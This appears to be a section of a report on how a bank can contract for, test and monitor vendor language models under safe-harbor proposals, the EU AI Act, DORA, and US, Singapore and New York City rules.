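Researchers have proposed legal protection for people who test in good faith. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked vendors to commit not to sue such researchers or suspend their accounts. Abraham and Bucknall have since proposed that regulators protect benchmarking done for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial motive and notify the vendor within a set time.

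Neither proposal is law, and the second might not cover a bank that compares two models before buying one, because that is a commercial purpose. But unlike an outside researcher, the bank has a contract to negotiate. It could ask for a clause that covers:

- the accounts and test environments it will use
- the kinds of attack and the largest number of attempts per day
- a telephone number that the vendor must call before suspending the account
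- the right to show results to auditors and regulators, and the conditions for publishing them

### Terms that support continuous testing

Facchini found that vendors' public terms guarantee neither a stable model nor notice of changes. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests that banks consider an addendum to vendor contracts that covers material changes to AI functions, incident reports, audit rights and liability. The table lists the terms that would help the bank's tests most. Most of what vendors already offer is in their documentation or product settings, so the bank would have to get it added to the contract.

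| Term | Why the bank needs it | What companies already offer |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed version for a stated period | A test result stays relevant long enough to be useful | Five of nine vendors document a name that customers can pin |
| Notice of changes to filters and serving as well as weights | The bank can retest at the right time | OpenAI's changelog includes some serving changes |
| A version record in every response | Staff can match each answer to a test | Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash |
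| Overlap between old and new versions | The bank can compare both and go back if the new one fails | OpenAI and Mistral state six months' notice before retirement |
| Permission to test | A red team does not cause an outage | AWS permits benchmarks |
| Access to logs | Staff can find the cause of a failure and the customers it affected | Bedrock can save every request and response |
| Notice of incidents | The bank can limit the harm before it has found the fault itself | Anthropic publishes incidents, but without a guaranteed deadline |

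Vendors have good reasons to refuse some of these terms in their strictest form. A vendor that learns of a serious jailbreak, for example, should not have to wait two weeks to change a filter. A reasonable compromise is advance notice of planned changes and notice of urgent ones within a day, so that the bank can rerun its usual test questions the next morning.

A version record should cover everything that can change an answer. Facchini argues that every response should identify the model version that produced it, but a model's name stays the same when the vendor changes a filter. The vendor could instead return a configuration identifier that changes whenever the weights, filters, routing rules or serving software change. The vendor would not have to reveal what it had changed, so it would give away few trade secrets. The bank could group its failures by identifier and see within hours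 whether they had all started with a new one.

The overlap should begin when the replacement becomes available, not when the vendor announces a retirement. The bank's plan for a forced upgrade took 13 weeks. If the vendor had announced the retirement six months ahead but released the replacement only four weeks before the shutdown, the bank would have had far too little time to test it.

For banks that buy a complete agent from an outside company, Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) recommends writing the agent's permissions into the contract in terms the bank can test. A customer-service agent might be allowed to answer account questions and book appointments but not to waive fees or issue refunds. The law firm suggests that the supplier report every action outside those limits, even if the contract provides compensation only for serious ones.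 This matters for testing because a harmless breach can be an early sign of a harmful one. Any new tool or permission would go through the contract's procedure for changes.

A small firm may be unable to negotiate these terms. It can still compare what vendors already offer, choose a host that keeps old versions available, and avoid giving the model permissions that would make an unannounced change damaging.

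### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and a company's duties under it depend on the company's role. If the bank also served customers in Ireland, the Act would distinguish between the vendor, which provides a general-purpose model, and whoever provides or uses a particular system built on that model.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give firms that build on their models enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, must also test them adversarially and report serious incidents to the authorities. A bank that uses one of these models benefits from the documentation, but the Act does not give it a right to hear about every new filter the provider adds.

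**Providers of high-risk systems** must manage risks throughout a system's life. They must test the system against measures and probability thresholds they set in advance, which is similar to a release gate. They must also assess whether the system complies with the Act before it goes into use, monitor its performance afterwards, and report serious incidents.

**Deployers of high-risk systems**, who use them in their work, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates and keep its logs for at least six months. If they find a serious risk, they must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial law.

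The 2026 amendment postponed most duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that answers fee questions and requests small refunds is probably not high-risk, although the bank still has to make clear to customers that they are talking to a machine. If the bank let the assistant assess whether customers could repay a loan, it would fall under the rules that apply from December 2027.

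A firm that buys a model can easily be a provider without realising it. If the bank builds a credit-scoring system on a vendor's model and puts it into service under its own name, the bank is the provider of that system, while the vendor remains the provider of the model. A firm that buys a complete system also becomes its provider in three situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
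- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, for instance by using a general office assistant to rank job applicants.

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. It sets no threshold for how much worse the system's answers must get before a change counts. If a vendor replaced the model behind the bank's credit-scoring system, the bank would have to decide whether the change was a substantial modification. That decision would be easier if the bank's original assessment described which model updates it expects and which tests each one must pass.

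Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of the new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Few deploying firms will come near that threshold. Abraham and Bucknall note that it mainly concerns fine-tuning and leaves out many other changes, such as new filters, which can alter a model's answers without any training.

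### Financial supervision

#### The United States

American banks used to follow SR 11-7, a 2011 guidance letter on how to validate and monitor the models used for lending and other decisions. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the same guidance.

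One section of the new guidance recommends that banks validate vendor products even if the vendor does not share its code, data or methods, and keep monitoring whether the products remain accurate, reliable and fit for purpose. But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The section therefore applies to a vendor's conventional credit-scoring model but not to the bank's assistant.

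The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. A bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it, although the Federal Reserve warns that regulators may still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. The guidance leaves banks to choose suitable controls for the AI it excludes, using their existing risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also says that regulators plan to ask banks for information about their use of generative and agentic AI.

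Bank examiners increased their scrutiny of AI without waiting for new guidance. In a June 2026 Reuters report, unnamed sources said examiners were asking banks about AI vendors, contingency plans and "kill switches" (CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). By October, examiners also wanted to know how banks limited and recorded the actions of AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank without a test record would have had trouble answering either set of questions.

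On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The federal government now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call AI, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots. It has 16 components, including vendor risk, performance monitoring and testing. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible harm increases, whatever the technology. For example, a simple program with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts (OCC, 2026).

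Examiners can use the framework's four risk levels, which depend on seven factors, including how easily the bank can reverse an action and how independently the system acts. According to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the highest level and unprompted messages from an agent to customers in the second-highest. The bank's assistant messages customers only in reply, but it can request refunds, so an examiner might well put it in the second-highest level too. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that changing an agent's permissions can alter its risk even if the model stays the same. The bank should therefore review the assistant's level before raising the refund limit.

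Steptoe also reports that the OCC recognises that validating a system only once has limits if its answers vary or if prompts, model updates or outside companies can change its behaviour. This is the strongest official American support for continuous testing of these models, but the framework creates no new legal duties. Mayer Brown notes that most of its language concerns what a bank "may" or "could" do.

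Existing consumer law still applies to the bank, and the OCC specifically mentions false statements about fees, rates, account status and policies. If the assistant tells customers that an overdraft costs £15 after the bank has cut the fee to £12, the bank still has legal duties to those customers, even though the vendor is responsible for the model. The framework suggests that after such a failure a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent check that the remedy is complete. This is much easier if the bank logged the documents used for each answer, because it can then find the 400 conversations that used the old fee schedule. Otherwise, it might have to contact everyone who asked about fees that month.

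#### The European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers their computer systems and the outside companies that supply them, including those that provide language models over the internet. A firm that uses such a supplier remains fully responsible for its own legal duties. It must keep a register of these contracts, report major technology incidents and test the systems behind its critical or important functions at least once a year.

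DORA also requires every contract to describe the service, state where the supplier processes data, and oblige the supplier to help when an incident occurs. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include measurable service levels, rights of audit and inspection, and a transition period in case the firm leaves the supplier. The supplier must notify the firm of any development that could materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels.

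That last duty gives the bank something close to the notice it wants, but only if the service levels measure the quality of the model's answers. If the vendor promises only that the model will be available 99.9% of the time, a new version that gives wrong answers could still meet the target, and the vendor would have nothing to report. The bank could add a service level for quality, such as a minimum score on 1,000 agreed questions. The vendor will probably accept responsibility only for the model and not for the bank's documents, so the questions should include all the information the model needs to answer them.

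A bank has to decide whether its chatbot is critical under DORA, and should record why. A chatbot that explains fees probably isn't critical, but one that customers depend on to block a stolen card might be.

#### Singapore

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions it supervises. Unlike the American guidance of April 2026, the proposal includes generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would list their AI uses and judge the importance of each by its possible impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Controls would cover the system's whole life, including testing, outside suppliers, monitoring and changes. The proposal lets institutions adapt these controls to the risk, so it does not prescribe how often they should repeat their tests.

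### Yearly audits and checks after a change

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that allows employers to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit.

A fixed audit date is easy to enforce, but it has little to do with when the tool changes. Suppose an auditor tests a hiring tool in January, and the vendor switches the same model name to a newer model in February. The employer can rely on the January result for another 11 months, even though nobody has audited the model that now ranks applicants.

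Facchini therefore argues that changes to the model should trigger new audits, and that vendors should have to announce those changes. Such a rule would have caught the February redirection. But a vendor cannot announce a fault it has not noticed, and vendors would have a reason to describe changes as minor. It would be safer to require a new audit after any announced change or any alarm from a change probe and, even without either, within a year of the last one.

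Facchini also suggests auditing classes of models instead of single models, because models from different vendors can share a bias. An employer could learn from such an audit which bias to look for in its next tool, but the audit would not replace a test of the tool itself.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a broader approach in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*. It recommends that firms monitor a system's behaviour in production and plan for incidents and changes. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI recommends policies for continuous monitoring of systems supplied by other companies. NIST leaves the intervals and limits to each firm. The bank could use the framework to check its programme for obvious gaps, but following it does not prove that the bank has complied with any law.

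### What counts as a material change

Several of these rules expect monitoring but leave the firm to decide when a change is large enough to require a full new assessment.

| Rule | Legal force | Checks after launch | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider monitors performance | A substantial modification, with no numerical limit |
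| DORA | Binding | Yearly tests of systems behind critical or important functions | A major change, which the firm has to identify |
| New York City's hiring law | Binding | A bias audit within the past year | Time alone |
| US model risk guidance | Not binding, and excludes generative AI | Ongoing monitoring | The bank's own policy |
| NIST's framework | Voluntary | Monitoring in production | The firm's own plan |

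Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger. A large shift in a model's abilities, a significant change in what it refuses, or a new dangerous ability would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in answers to a large fixed set of prompts would require the vendor to update its documentation. The vendor would also have to disclose any change to a component, such as a filter, a system prompt or a routing rule, within a fixed time, even if nobody had measured an effect on the answers.

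They do not settle how large each shift should be, and they acknowledge that vendors could tune their models to the chosen prompts while behaviour drifts elsewhere. Basing notices on component changes avoids both problems because the vendor only has to report that it changed something. But vendors make many such changes, and a bank that received 30 notices a week would soon stop reading them.

The bank can adapt this approach by requiring the vendor, in its contract, to report component changes in a machine-readable format. Each report would automatically start a run of the bank's short regression set. The contract would define a change as material if it lowered the score on the 1,000 agreed questions by more than two percentage points and a second run confirmed the drop. The bank could then keep the old version for another three months or end the contract without a penalty.

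Both sides would see 500 of the questions, and an independent tester would hold the other 500. The vendor could then check most changes before release but could not tune the model to the whole set. With 1,000 questions, a two-point drop could still be chance, so the contract should also require a question-by-question comparison. Without this, the bank and the vendor could spend the three months arguing over whether anything had changed.
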